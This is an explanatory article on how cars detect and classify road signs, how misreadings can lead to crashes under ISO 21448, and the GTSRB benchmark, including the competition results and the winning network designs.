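# Road-Sign Recognition in Assisted and Automated Driving, and the LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN Benchmarks

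## What road-sign recognition does in a car

Traffic-sign recognition finds road signs in the images from a car's camera, identifies each one, and passes the result to the driver or to the systems that control the car. Most people know it as a small picture of a speed-limit sign on the dashboard. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least 13 of the 15 leading car brands in the United States offer camera-based sign recognition, based on their websites and manuals. Since July 2024, new cars in the European Union have also had to include a related function, intelligent speed assistance, which determines the speed limit and warns or restrains a driver who exceeds it.

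Road signs suit computer vision because people designed them to stand out and laws fix their shapes, colours and symbols. *Vision-Based Traffic Sign Detection and Analysis for Intelligent Driver Assistance Systems* (Møgelmose, Trivedi and Moeslund, 2012), a survey of the field, explains that many European signs follow the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals. Under the convention, circular signs indicate prohibitions (including speed limits), triangular signs give warnings, and octagonal signs mean stop. An engineer who wants to detect a red-rimmed circular sign therefore knows nearly everything about its appearance in advance, which is not true of a pedestrian or a dog.

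### Finding the sign

Suppose a car is approaching a German 50 km/h sign, with a camera behind the windscreen recording 30 frames a second. The software has to find where in the frame the sign is (detection) and decide which type of sign it is (classification).

Older detectors searched directly for the colours and shapes that the law prescribes for signs. The one in *DARTS* (2018) smooths the frame, extracts the edges and applies a circle Hough transform, which counts how many edge points lie on each possible circle. A circle with a high count is probably a round sign. Most newer systems use a neural network that outputs boxes around likely signs. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, built such a system on a $399 computer that fits on a dashboard. Their detector does not distinguish between types of sign. The software drops any box too small to read and widens the rest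 by a fifth of their width on each side, so that a slightly misplaced box does not cut off the sign's rim. It then crops the image to each box and resizes the crop to the fixed dimensions that the classifier needs.

Distance is the main difficulty at this stage. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip maker Qualcomm, reports that a sign 200 metres away may cover only 10 × 10 pixels. At that size, the digits inside the rim are too blurred to read. Waiting for a better view leaves less time to respond, since a car travelling at 108 km/h covers the last 100 metres in about 3.3 seconds.

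Detection and classification can also fail separately. The system that Mishra and colleagues built had a detection score of 73.1% over all their videos, but only 56.6% on unlit rural roads. The precision of its labels fell much less, from 75.2% to 68.1%. Darkness mostly made the detector miss signs, so the classifier never received them.

### Naming the sign

The classifier is usually a convolutional network. Its input image is a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. The network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right produces a large output at a vertical edge that is bright on the left and dark on the right. The outputs form a new grid, and the next layer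 slides its own filters across that. Later layers can therefore respond to combinations of edges, such as an arc of the sign's rim or the closed loop that distinguishes a 6 from a 5. The last layer converts these responses into a score for each class of sign.

Developers set the network's weights by training it on images that people have labelled. They run the images through the network and compute the loss, a number that grows as the scores get further from the correct labels. An algorithm then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. To check whether the network works on new images, the developers test it on a test set of labelled images that they kept out of training. Accuracy is the fraction of test images that the network labels correctly.

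How developers divide images between training and testing affects the accuracy they measure. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, started from 1,307 series of German sign images, each showing one physical sign as a car approached it. They kept each series whole, using 522 for training, 392 for calibrating their error estimates and 392 for testing. If they had divided the images individually, the test set would have contained near-copies of training images, which would have inflated the measured accuracy. They also added artificial rain, darkness, dirt and blur. Their network labelled 92.1% of the test images correctly.

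Suppose a network has only three possible sign labels, and the crop of the 50 sign produces raw scores of 2, 5 and 3 for them. A function called softmax raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total, here 175.9.

| Sign | Raw score | *e* to that power | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 2 | 7.4 | 4.2% |
| 50 km/h | 5 | 148.4 | 84.4% |
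| 80 km/h | 3 | 20.1 | 11.4% |

The label is 50 km/h, the class with the largest share, and the confidence is that share, 84.4%. A real network does the same calculation over more classes. Many systems then apply a confidence threshold. The software in *DARTS* accepts the top label only if its confidence is high enough and otherwise treats the patch as a false alarm. This reading would pass a threshold of 80%, but a threshold of 90% would make the car discard it even though it is correct.

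Softmax does not guarantee that 84.4% is the chance that the label is right. Neural networks tend to be over-confident, and predictions made with 90% confidence might be correct only 80% of the time, according to *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024). The shares also add up to 100% whatever the picture shows, so a network without a class for "none of these" will label a pizza advertisement as some road sign, and only the threshold can reject that label.

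### Combining the frames

A car can combine readings of a sign from several frames. Tracking software predicts where each box should appear next and links the boxes that belong to the same physical sign. The system built by Mishra and colleagues keeps the last five labels for each sign and outputs the most frequent. Once a label is frequent enough and has high enough confidence, the system locks it and replaces it only if there is stronger evidence for another label. This raised accuracy on their videos from 64.8% to 75.3%.

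Groß and colleagues tried a plain majority vote across frames, which cut the average error rate from 7.89% to 5.57%. By the tenth image of a sign, the rate was down to 3.69%, partly because the sign had grown larger in the frame. Voting would help much more if errors were independent. If each frame had an independent 8% chance of error, half or more of ten frames would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. But a steamed-up lens or a dirty sign spoils every frame in much the same way, and voting cannot correct an error that occurs in all of them.

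Road signs are harder to detect in video than in still pictures. Mishra and colleagues tested three published systems on both and found that their detection scores were 20 to 30 percentage points lower on video. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between its box and the true box is at least half of the area that the two cover together. The system that did best on stills dropped from 94.5% to 65.7%. The stills came from the same recordings but excluded frames with severe glare or blur, which accounts for part of the drop. The videos also show Indian roads at night, so the drop could well be smaller on a sunny German motorway.

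Production cars often add a longer memory, and keep a detected sign stored until they have passed its position.

### Similar signs, foreign signs and other people's signs

Standardised designs make signs easy to find but also easy to confuse. *Defuse* (2021) reproduces the German benchmark's class list, which contains eight speed limits from 20 to 120 km/h. All eight signs share the same disc and red rim and differ only in their digits, which are the first part to blur. In the United States, the signs for maximum and minimum speed look much alike. Faded paint, bent posts and bad light, all of which Møgelmose and colleagues list among the standing problems, make recognition harder still.

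Sign designs also differ between countries. Swedish speed limits have a yellow background where German ones have white. Sweden recently redrew the running children on one of its warning signs, and a car camera misread the new sign as a roadworks sign until developers added the design. Hana Stolařová, who leads development of sign recognition at the parts supplier Valeo, described the error in *Jak funguje čtení značek v autě?*, an article on the Czech motoring site Auto.cz. Lazar and colleagues trained a detector on data from 14 European countries and measured its average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises with the signs found and falls with false detections. It scored 0.55 on European data and 0.38 on recordings from more than 60 countries. The sensors were the same in both, so the drop came from differences in the signs and scenes. Training on the wider collection raised the score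 there to 0.65.

Some signs that the software reads correctly do not apply to the car. Møgelmose and colleagues show a photograph with two stop signs in view, one of which belongs to another road. A limit may hold only for an exit lane, for cars with trailers, or when the road is wet. During a demonstration drive through Prague with Auto.cz, Valeo's test car passed a bus and read a limit of 100 km/h from a sticker on it. The system has to judge whether a sign is meant for the car, and better classification does not help with this, because the sticker really did show 100. The Qualcomm design checks whether the sign stands near the drivable area on a map, how far away it is and whether it faces the car. A separate classifier then checks whether the sign's content applies to the car's path.

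### Camera and map

A car can also get speed limits from a map, by finding its position by satellite and reading the limit stored for that stretch of road. The map can include limits that no sign displays, while a camera can detect temporary signs at roadworks that are missing from the map. According to Mercedes-Benz's manual, the car compares camera readings with the navigation map and can update the displayed limit when it enters a town or turns at a junction, even if the camera has detected no sign.

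Speed limits taken from map data can also be wrong. Tesla's *Speed Assist*, from an older Model 3 manual, warns that satellite positioning can place the car on a motorway when it is on a street alongside, giving the wrong limit. Auto.cz reports that when the Czech D3 motorway got a 150 km/h limit, a new Fiat Panda and a new Audi Q7 did not use it because their data dated from a time when no Czech road allowed more than 130 km/h. Some limits also depend on the time of day or the weather. If the map includes such a limit, a car with Tesla's *Intelligent Speed Assist* shows it below the ordinary limit, and the driver must judge whether it applies.

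The camera may read 30 where the map lists 50. The carmaker decides which source the developers should trust more, Stolařová told Auto.cz. According to Jalopnik's *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*, General Motors' sign recognition relies on navigation data, most other makers' systems rely on the camera, and Maserati's uses both. Two cars can therefore show different limits after passing the same sign, even when both work as intended. A wrong limit on the dashboard is weak evidence that the camera misread the sign, since the car may have used the map's limit instead of a correct camera reading.

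### What the car does with the result

In the simplest use of road-sign recognition, the car displays the speed limit and may sound a chime when the driver exceeds it. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard classification of driving automation, defines six levels, from 0 to 5. It excludes from its scope systems that only inform or warn, because the driver still does all the driving. If the system misreads a sign, the car may display the wrong limit, sound a needless chime or fail to sound a needed one. A driver who does 90 through a village because the display showed 90 is still responsible for the offence.

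In the second use, the reading can change the car's speed while a driver supervises. Mercedes-Benz cars can pass the detected limit to the speed limiter or to the adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead. PAVE's public-education handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) states that at Levels 1 and 2 the person behind the wheel is still driving, even with both feet off the pedals. If the system misreads a 30 sign as an 80, the car may speed up by itself, and the safeguard is the driver noticing and braking. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* warns owners that the function may show the wrong limit or fail to control speed properly, and that they are responsible for keeping to the limit.

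In automated driving, which covers Levels 3 to 5, nobody has to supervise the car while the system drives. According to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, a person must be ready to take over on request at Level 3, and from Level 4 the people on board are passengers. A misread sign can then affect whether the car stops or gives way, as well as its speed, before anyone corrects the mistake. Developers compensate by using other sources of information. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, maps an area's stop signs before its cars start work there, and the cars compare that map with live sensor data. Waymo (2020) likened the maps to a memory that complements the sensors. If the cameras miss a permanent stop sign, it is still on the map. A temporary one that a road crew put up that morning may not be, so the car depends much more on reading it correctly.

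These levels apply to the feature in use, not to the car. On a single trip, a misread sign can put the wrong picture on the display, and the same misreading can make the car speed up unintentionally once the driver has switched on the cruise control.

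## How a misread sign can lead to a crash

A wrong speed limit on a dashboard can cause harm only if the car or its driver acts on it and a person is in the way. The chance of that depends heavily on what the error was and where it happened.

### Four kinds of failure

Suppose a car should slow to 30 km/h at the edge of a village, and it drives through at 80. There are four possible explanations:

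- The system missed the sign, perhaps because a parked lorry hid it, and kept the old limit.
- The system found the sign but read it as an 80.
- The system read the 30 correctly but treated it as belonging to a side road.
- The system read the 30 correctly and applied it to the right road, but the car did not obey. The software that plans the car's speed may have a flaw, or the driver may have pressed the accelerator.

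These failures look the same to a pedestrian, but each needs a different repair. A better classifier fixes only the case where the system read a 30 sign as an 80. Tests on cropped photographs of signs also measure only that failure, because someone has already found the sign and no car has to respond to it.

### Missed stop signs

A car that misses a stop sign carries on at the same speed into a junction where drivers on the other road expect it to stop.

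In the United States, 12,036 people died in 2022 in crashes involving an intersection or driveway, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *About Intersection Safety*. Of these, 4,204 died at traffic signals and 7,832 at places with stop signs, yield signs or no control, which the page groups together. Figures for stop signs alone are older. Of the 13,627 vehicles NHTSA counted in fatal crashes at stop signs in 1999 and 2000, 21% had failed to obey the sign and 23% had failed to yield. Texas police named disregard of a stop sign or light as a factor in at least 3,972 crashes in 2024, 59 of them fatal, according to TxDOT's *Crash Contributing Factors 2024* (2025).

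Nearly all of these drivers were presumably reading the signs themselves, so the figures show what happens when a car fails to stop but don't measure how often software is to blame. They also show that a car could recognise every stop sign and still pull out in front of someone. SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute, summarises an older study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in which about two-thirds of crashes at stop signs involved drivers who said they had stopped first, although drivers have an obvious reason to say that. The smaller group who failed to stop accounted for more serious injuries.

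### Limits read too high

If the system reads a 30 km/h sign as a 50, the car may travel 20 km/h too fast past people on foot. The stopping distance shows why that matters. It has two parts: the distance the car covers before the brakes come on, which is speed times reaction time, and the braking distance, which is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. With one second of reaction and hard braking at 7 m/s², the distances are:

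| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 8.3 m | 5.0 m | 13.3 m |
| 50 km/h | 13.9 m | 13.8 m | 27.7 m |
| 80 km/h | 22.2 m | 35.3 m | 57.5 m |

If a child steps into the road 13.5 metres ahead, a car travelling at 30 km/h stops just in time. At 50 km/h, the car reaches the child before it begins to brake and hits them at full speed. If the child is 20 metres away, the car stops with nearly 7 metres to spare at the lower speed, but at the higher speed it hits the child at about 37 km/h.

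*The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (2019), a meta-analysis of 20 studies, estimates that a pedestrian hit at 30 km/h has a 5% risk of death. The risk doubles by 37 km/h, reaches one half at 59 km/h and is 90% at 80 km/h. Each extra 1 km/h raises the odds of death by 11% on average, which implies a risk of just under 30% at 50 km/h.

The exact numbers are uncertain. The meta-analysis found evidence of publication bias, so the published studies may not represent all the research. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024) used 202 recent US crashes and found a risk of death of 1% at 20 mph (32 km/h), 19% at 35 mph (56 km/h) and over 80% at 50 mph (80 km/h). The pooled studies in the meta-analysis imply about twice the IIHS risk at 35 mph, but the risk rises steeply in both across the range of posted speed limits.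 The type of vehicle also affects the risk of serious injury, which at 27 mph was 62% for a pedestrian hit by a typical pickup and 30% for one hit by a typical car. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2025) is the peer-reviewed version of the IIHS work.

### Limits read too low, and limits that do not exist

A car that brakes for no visible reason endangers whoever is behind it. Khan and Vijay, in *Validation of Safety of the Intended Functionality for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe a car travelling at 100 km/h with another close behind. The first car passes a billboard showing how many lives have been saved, and its software mistakes the number for a speed limit.

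Suppose a car slows from 100 km/h to a false limit of 40 km/h, and the driver behind reacts one second later and brakes equally hard. The gap between the cars shrinks by the drop in speed times the delay, which is 16.7 m/s times one second, or about 17 metres, however hard the first car brakes. A driver following 10 metres behind would hit the first car, but one following 28 metres behind, a one-second gap at 100 km/h, would not, unless they were looking at a phone and took two seconds to react. An unnecessary slowdown therefore usually causes a crash only if the driver behind also makes a mistake. Gentle braking helps by giving that driver more time to notice.

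Some systems also display speed limits that do not exist. Fleetpoint reports that the British organisation Thatcham Research found cars showing 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph, none of which is a legal limit on UK roads. Thatcham warns that a car may brake or accelerate unexpectedly if its adaptive cruise control uses such a reading, and wants carmakers to filter out limits that do not exist in the country concerned. Such a filter would be simple to add and would help, but it would miss a wrong reading that is a legal limit, such as 30 mph on a 70 mph road.

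### Why accuracy is a poor measure of safety

Two systems might each process 1,000 signs and get 990 right. One reads ten 130 km/h signs as 120, which slightly delays some drivers. The other misses ten stop signs and sends a car into ten junctions without stopping. Both systems are 99% accurate, even if those ten were the only stop signs in the set and the second system missed them all.

Accuracy also doesn't reflect the direction of an error. Reading a speed limit of 30 as 80 counts the same as reading 80 as 30, but the first error can cause a car to hit a pedestrian at a speed that very few survive, while the second is mostly an annoyance.

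A better measure would multiply each error's frequency by its expected harm and add up the results. This is hard in practice because the harm depends on the place and time. Reading a 30 as a 50 outside a school at 8:30 in the morning is much worse than doing so on the same street at midnight. Developers still have to compare harms when they set the confidence threshold. Raising it makes the car accept fewer false limits from billboards but miss more real stop signs, so they have to decide how many needless slowdowns are worth one missed stop.

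### From a misreading to a crash

Four conditions have to hold before a misreading causes a crash.

*The system acts on the error.* A wrong speed limit on a display can cause harm only if the driver believes it over the sign, but cruise control and driverless software can act on the error directly.

*No map or memory corrects it.* A map that lists a permanent stop sign protects supervised and driverless cars if their software uses it. Memory is less reliable. Wang and colleagues point out that when a car stores each detected sign until it passes that sign, one correct detection is enough to prevent a miss, but one false detection is enough to store a sign that is not there. If a car gets ten independent looks at a stop sign, with a 20% chance of failing each time, it will miss the sign completely about once in ten million approaches. If it gets ten independent looks at a billboard, each with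 a 1% chance of producing a false speed limit, it will store a false limit on nearly 10% of approaches. Real errors tend to repeat from frame to frame, so complete misses are more common than these figures suggest, and false limits are less common.

*The driver does not intervene.* Driver intervention is the main safeguard in a supervised car, and it works better for some errors than others. If the car misreads a 30 as an 80 and accelerates at 1.5 m/s², it gains about 16 km/h in three seconds. An attentive driver will probably feel that and brake. If the car misses a stop sign, the driver feels no change because the car just keeps going. A car braking gently from 50 km/h, at 3 m/s², has to start 32 metres before the line. A driver who takes a second to react and then brakes hard needs nearly 28 metres. So a driver who waits to see whether the car will stop has about 4 metres, or a third of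 a second, to realise that it won't.

A driverless car has no driver to do this. Level 3 automation, in which a person must take over on request, is hardly better for this hazard, because the system requests a takeover when it detects a problem, and it has not detected one if it misreads a sign with high confidence.

*Someone is in the way.* This depends largely on chance, equally for both kinds of car. Suppose a vehicle crosses a junction every 30 seconds on average, and the two cars can collide only if they arrive within a second of each other. A car that runs the stop sign then has roughly a 1 in 15 chance of a collision. If a vehicle crosses only every ten minutes, the chance is about 1 in 300. The other driver may still brake in time, or the car's sensors may detect the crossing vehicle even though they missed the sign.

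### How rare errors add up

If a person passes 40 signs a day in a car that misreads 1% of them, the car will make an average of 146 misreadings a year. The 1% is a round number, and road trials of speed-limit displays have found higher error rates. Nearly all of these misreadings will be harmless, which is why drivers can put up with such systems, but across many cars the rare harmful ones add up.

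The following example uses invented probabilities to show how the four conditions combine. Suppose one misreading in ten would make the car do something dangerous, maps and memory fail to correct one in ten of those, the driver fails to intervene one time in a hundred, and someone is in the way one time in a hundred. Multiplied together, these probabilities give one crash per million misreadings. One car would crash this way about once in 6,800 years, and a million cars would have about 146 such crashes a year. Without the driver, and with everything else unchanged, the million cars would have 14,600 a year. A developer who removes the driver therefore has to make the rest of the system about a hundred times better to get back to 146.

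The multiplication also assumes that the conditions are independent, and they often aren't. Low morning sun can blind the camera at the same hour that children walk to school. A driver whose car has read signs correctly for months may stop checking its readings. Both make the probability of a crash higher than the calculated product.

### Hazards with no broken part

Traditional safety engineering for car electronics deals with faults, such as a short circuit or a software bug. The standard for this, ISO 26262, is based on the assumption that a car is safe if everything works as intended. That assumption fails for sign recognition, because a car can mistake a billboard for a speed limit sign even when the camera has no fault and the software runs exactly as its developers wrote it.

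Engineers use a separate standard for such cases, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). Safety of the intended functionality, usually shortened to SOTIF, means the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which the standard divides into two types. An insufficiency of specification is an incomplete description of what the system should do. One of the standard's examples is an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process because the developers left it out of the specification. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a camera's inability to resolve the digits on a distant sign.

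An insufficiency does no harm until something activates it, which the standard calls a triggering condition. In the billboard case, the chain runs as follows:

1. The billboard, with its large number, is the triggering condition.
2. It activates a performance insufficiency, since the software cannot reliably tell such a number from a speed limit.
3. The software outputs a false limit and the car brakes, which is the hazardous behaviour.
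4. A car close behind turns the hazard into a hazardous event.
5. Harm follows if neither driver gains control in time.

A driver can also start the chain of events that leads to a crash. In ISO's example, a driver switches on a motorway function in a town, and the car fails to detect and react to a stop sign. ISO calls this direct misuse, and developers have to consider it if it is reasonably foreseeable. Falling asleep while supervising the car is indirect misuse, because it leaves the driver unable to correct the car's error but does not cause that error.

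Khan and Vijay, of the engineering company Tata Elxsi, applied the 2019 version of this process to intelligent speed assistance. They judged the risk from the billboard unacceptable because a rear-end collision could injure people and a driver relying on the system might be too slow to correct the speed. To reduce the risk, they compared each detected limit with a detailed map and alerted the driver to take over if the two disagreed. They then repeated the analysis, judged the remaining risk acceptable, and described test scenes with the billboard, fog and darkness. In one simulation, a car travelling at 60 km/h detected a 40 km/h sign, checked it against the map and slowed to 40 km/h.

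The map check is sensible, but the alert is a weak point. Khan and Vijay rejected the original design because the driver might not react in time, and the new design still depends on that reaction, though it now warns the driver. The simulation shows that the software can work, but not how often it would fail on real roads.

Under the standard, developers must also set an acceptance criterion, such as no more than one accident in a given number of kilometres, with the number derived from traffic statistics. They must then argue from tests that the car meets it, allowing for conditions that occur together, like the low sun and the schoolchildren. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that ISO 21448 separates the chance of meeting a triggering condition from the chance of being in a situation where it can do harm, and requires engineers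 to account for the dependence between them.

Hazards nobody has thought of are the hardest to address. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them, and it aims to reduce the number of hazardous ones, both known and unknown. Engineers can test a known billboard directly, but for unknown hazards they have to rely on long road tests, randomised tests and monitoring after the car is on sale. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects that the standard still presumes developers can write a complete enough specification before release. Signs are a fair test of that presumption because road authorities keep introducing new ones and advertisers keep printing large numerals. ISO has had the standard marked for revision since October 2025.

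ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, covers hazards such as snow on a stop sign but excludes cybersecurity threats, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434. A sticker designed to make a neural network misread the sign is harder to assign to either standard, because it is a deliberate attack but the attacker never touches the car or its software. The snow and the sticker may expose much the same weakness in the classifier, but a team that tests only for snow, glare and dirt could easily miss it.

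## GTSRB: the German benchmark and its comparison of people and machines

Researchers need to know how well a classifier reads ordinary signs before they can measure how much a sticker or a layer of snow reduces its accuracy. In 2011, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) gave them a common test, with about 51,800 cropped images of German signs in 43 classes. A team at the Institut für Neuroinformatik at Ruhr-Universität Bochum built it for a competition in which one program made fewer errors than the people who took the same test.

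### Scores that nobody could compare

*Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012), the fullest account of the benchmark, lists results from earlier studies. One classifier for 23 types of sign got 94% right on 1,700 images. Another study reported up to 95% on 98 British images. A third reached 97%, but with only six classes. These scores are almost no help in judging which method was best, because choosing among six classes is easier than choosing among 23, and on 98 images a single error changes the score by about one percentage point. Most of the data was also private, so researchers could not compare their methods on the same images.

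Some of the scores may also have been too high. One speed-limit classifier scored 92.4%, and a system for Spanish signs scored 95.5% on about 36,000 images. In both cases, it was unclear whether pictures of the same physical sign appeared in both the training and test sets.

### From ten hours of video to 43 classes

The Bochum team recorded about 10 hours of daytime video on various types of German road in March, October and November 2010, at 25 frames a second. They labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes. Three rules then cut the collection down:

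1. Drop any sign with fewer than 30 images.
2. Drop any class with fewer than nine signs.
3. From each remaining sign, keep 30 images at equal intervals.

This left 51,840 images in 43 classes. Each track is a series of 30 images of one physical sign. No sign has more than one track, according to Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB dataset*, so the collection contains 1,728 different signs.

The third rule corrects for the car's speed. A car may record anywhere from five to 250 images of a sign, depending on how fast it passes. Stop signs and low speed-limit signs stand where traffic is slow, so without the rule they would have filled the collection with nearly identical pictures. The team kept more than one image per sign because the images in a track still differ. The distant ones are tiny, the close ones often have motion blur, and the light and background change as the car approaches.

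The first two rules made the benchmark easier than recognizing signs on the road. Thirty images take 1.2 seconds to record, so the benchmark excluded signs that came into view late or went past quickly. It also excluded 27 of the 70 classes, mostly rare signs, for which a classifier has few training examples.

The team then split the collection at random within each class, but kept all the images from each track together. Half of the images went into a basic training set, a quarter into a validation set for comparing designs, and a quarter into the test set. The first two sets now form the official training set of 39,209 images from 1,307 signs. The test set has 12,630 images from 421 signs.

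If the team had instead set aside a quarter of the images at random, an average test image would have had about 22 of the other 29 images from its track in the training set, and these near-copies would have inflated the scores. Choosing a validation set at random from the training images has the same problem. The team also shuffled the test images so that entrants could not identify those showing the same physical sign and combine their predictions.

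### The competition

The first round took place online in January 2011 and attracted more than 20 teams. The website showed each team its score immediately and at first allowed any number of attempts. *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2011) reports that a few teams flooded the leaderboard with entries that apparently differed only in their settings. When a team keeps whichever settings get the highest score, it fits its method to the quirks of the test images, so the score overstates how well the method will do on new ones. In response, the organisers limited each team to ten submissions.

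The final, on 2 August 2011, had much stricter rules. According to the competition's news page, Institut für Neuroinformatik's *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, entrants received new test images at the start of a conference session, had about 80 minutes to process them during four talks, and could submit only one result. Labelling by hand in that time would have meant getting through more than two and a half images per second.

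| Entrant | Accuracy | Approximate errors in 12,630 images |
|---|---|---|
| Committee of convolutional networks | 99.46% | 68 |
| Best person | 99.22% | 98 |
| Average person | 98.84% | 146 |
| Multi-scale convolutional network | 98.31% | 213 |
| Random forest | 96.14% | 487 |
| Linear classifier | 95.68% | 545 |

The last two methods used a fixed summary of the edges in each image, known as histograms of oriented gradients, instead of learning their own filters. The software scales the image to 40 × 40 pixels, divides it into 64 cells of 5 × 5 pixels, and records how strongly the edges in each cell run in each of eight directions. It then groups the cells into 49 overlapping blocks of four and adjusts the contrast in each block, which gives 49 × 4 × 8 = 1,568 numbers. The linear classifier, which the organisers supplied as a baseline, computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class.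 The random forest passes them through 500 decision trees, each built on a different random part of the training data, and takes a majority vote.

A method that simple got more than 95% of the images right, so most of GTSRB is easy. Good methods differ in how well they classify the remaining few hundred images.

### The people who took the test

Stallkamp and colleagues measured human accuracy twice. In the first experiment, they divided the test images among 32 people in random batches of 400, so that only one person saw each image. For each image, the person saw the original crop, an enlarged copy, and an enlarged copy with more contrast, then clicked a button for one of the 43 classes. Together they classified 98.84% of the images correctly.

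An individual's score in that experiment depended partly on luck, because some batches contained more blurred images than others. For the second experiment, the team therefore gave eight volunteers the same 500 images from the validation set. The volunteer who did best, the "best person" in the results, then labelled all 12,630 test images over several sessions and got 99.22% right.

Some human errors may have been accidental clicks. In a similar experiment for the online round, with 36 people, the program moved on after a single click, and several participants reported hitting the wrong button. The organisers planned to change the program before the final.

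### How the committee works

The winning entry came from IDSIA, a Swiss research institute. It combines 25 convolutional networks with the same layers, which process an image as follows:

1. The software crops the image to the sign and resizes it to 48 × 48 pixels in three colours.
2. The first layer slides 100 filters of 7 × 7 pixels across the image. A filter seven pixels wide fits into 48 pixels at 42 positions, so each one produces a grid of 42 × 42 numbers, or map.
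3. A pooling layer divides each map into squares of 2 × 2 and keeps only the largest number in each, which leaves 21 × 21. If an edge moves by one pixel, the largest number often stays the same, so the network tolerates small shifts in the sign's position.
4. The next layer applies 150 filters of 4 × 4 to all 100 maps at once. Its maps measure 18 × 18, and pooling reduces them to 9 × 9.
5. A third layer with 250 filters of 4 × 4 produces maps of 6 × 6, which pooling reduces to 3 × 3.
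6. The resulting 2,250 numbers go to a layer of 300 units, each connected to all of them, and then to 43 outputs, one for each class of sign.

Each time an image was used in training, the software shifted, rotated and rescaled it slightly at random, so the network almost never received exactly the same image twice.

To build the committee, the team made four copies of the image set, each with a different contrast adjustment. They trained five networks on the originals and five on each copy, starting from different random weights, and averaged the outputs of all 25. Training took 37 hours on four graphics cards, according to *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012).

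Averaging helps for the same reason as voting across frames does, since the networks make partly different errors. *Evaluating the Effects of Convolutional Neural Network Committees* reports that the members of a later 20-network ensemble averaged 98.96% accuracy on GTSRB separately and reached 99.65% together, reducing the number of errors from about 131 to 44.

The committee's confidence tended to be low when it misread an image, so low confidence was a useful warning of an error. Its second choice was correct for more than 80% of the 68 images it got wrong. When Cireşan and colleagues discarded every reading with a confidence below 0.51, they lost 1% of the images and the error rate fell to 0.24%. A threshold of 0.94 left only one error but discarded 6.67% of the images, about 842, of which some 775 had been read correctly. A car that will see the sign again a moment later could easily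 tolerate that loss. However, the team worked out both thresholds from the test results, so the thresholds would probably work less well on new signs.

### How the multi-scale network works

The multi-scale network came second among the programs. GTSRB-CNN, one of the two networks on which researchers later tested altered stop signs, copies its design. Pierre Sermanet and LeCun (2011) describe that design in *Traffic sign recognition with multi-scale convolutional networks*. It has two stages that extract features and a classifier that turns them into a label.

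The software scales each input image to 32 × 32 pixels. For the final, the team converted the images to greyscale and evened out their contrast.

In the first stage, filters slide across the image and produce maps, as in the committee. A function then squeezes each number into a fixed range and removes any minus sign, so that an edge from dark to light counts the same as one from light to dark. Local normalisation then subtracts the average of the surrounding numbers and divides by their spread. For example, a digit's edge might give a value of 120 in sunlight, where its neighbours average 100 with a spread of 20, and 12 in shade, where they average 10 with a spread of 2. Both values become 1, so the next stage receives the same signal in sun and shade. Finally, pooling shrinks the maps.

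The second stage repeats the same steps on the first stage's maps. Each number now depends on a larger area of the sign, so it can respond to a whole digit or a stretch of the rim.

The classifier receives the output of the last stage and also that of the first stage, through a connection that skips the second. This makes the design "multi-scale". In a conventional network, the classifier receives only the output of the last stage.

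The extra connection helps because each round of pooling discards some information about exact positions. The second stage's output describes the overall layout well, but a 30 sign and an 80 sign have the same layout. They differ in whether the left side of the first digit is open or closed, and the first stage's maps record such details more precisely.

Sermanet and LeCun also enlarged the training set fivefold with slightly shifted, rotated and rescaled copies. In the online round, an earlier version of their network that used colour scored 98.97% against IDSIA's 98.98%, a difference of about one image. For the final, IDSIA added more networks to its committee and most of the contrast adjustments, and made about a third as many errors as the multi-scale network. The two rounds used different images, so their results are not strictly comparable, but the extra networks and adjustments probably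 account for much of IDSIA's lead.

### Where people and networks went wrong

Stallkamp and colleagues sorted the signs into six groups and scored each entrant on each group:

| Group | Committee | Best person | Multi-scale network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 99.47% | 98.32% | 98.61% |
| Other prohibitions | 99.93% | 99.87% | 99.87% |
| Ends of restrictions | 99.72% | 98.89% | 94.44% |
| Mandatory signs (blue discs) | 99.89% | 100% | 97.18% |
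| Warnings (triangles) | 99.07% | 99.21% | 98.03% |
| Signs with a distinctive shape, such as stop | 99.22% | 100% | 98.63% |

The committee's lead over the best person comes from speed-limit signs, which make up a third of the test set. The person misread about 70 of them and the committee about 22. On all the other signs together, the person made about 28 errors and the committee about 46.

Most of the person's errors came from small, blurred digits, and nearly all the rest came from warning triangles with similar pictures. At low resolution, an exclamation mark looks like a traffic light, and a winding road looks like a leaping deer because both appear as a diagonal black band.

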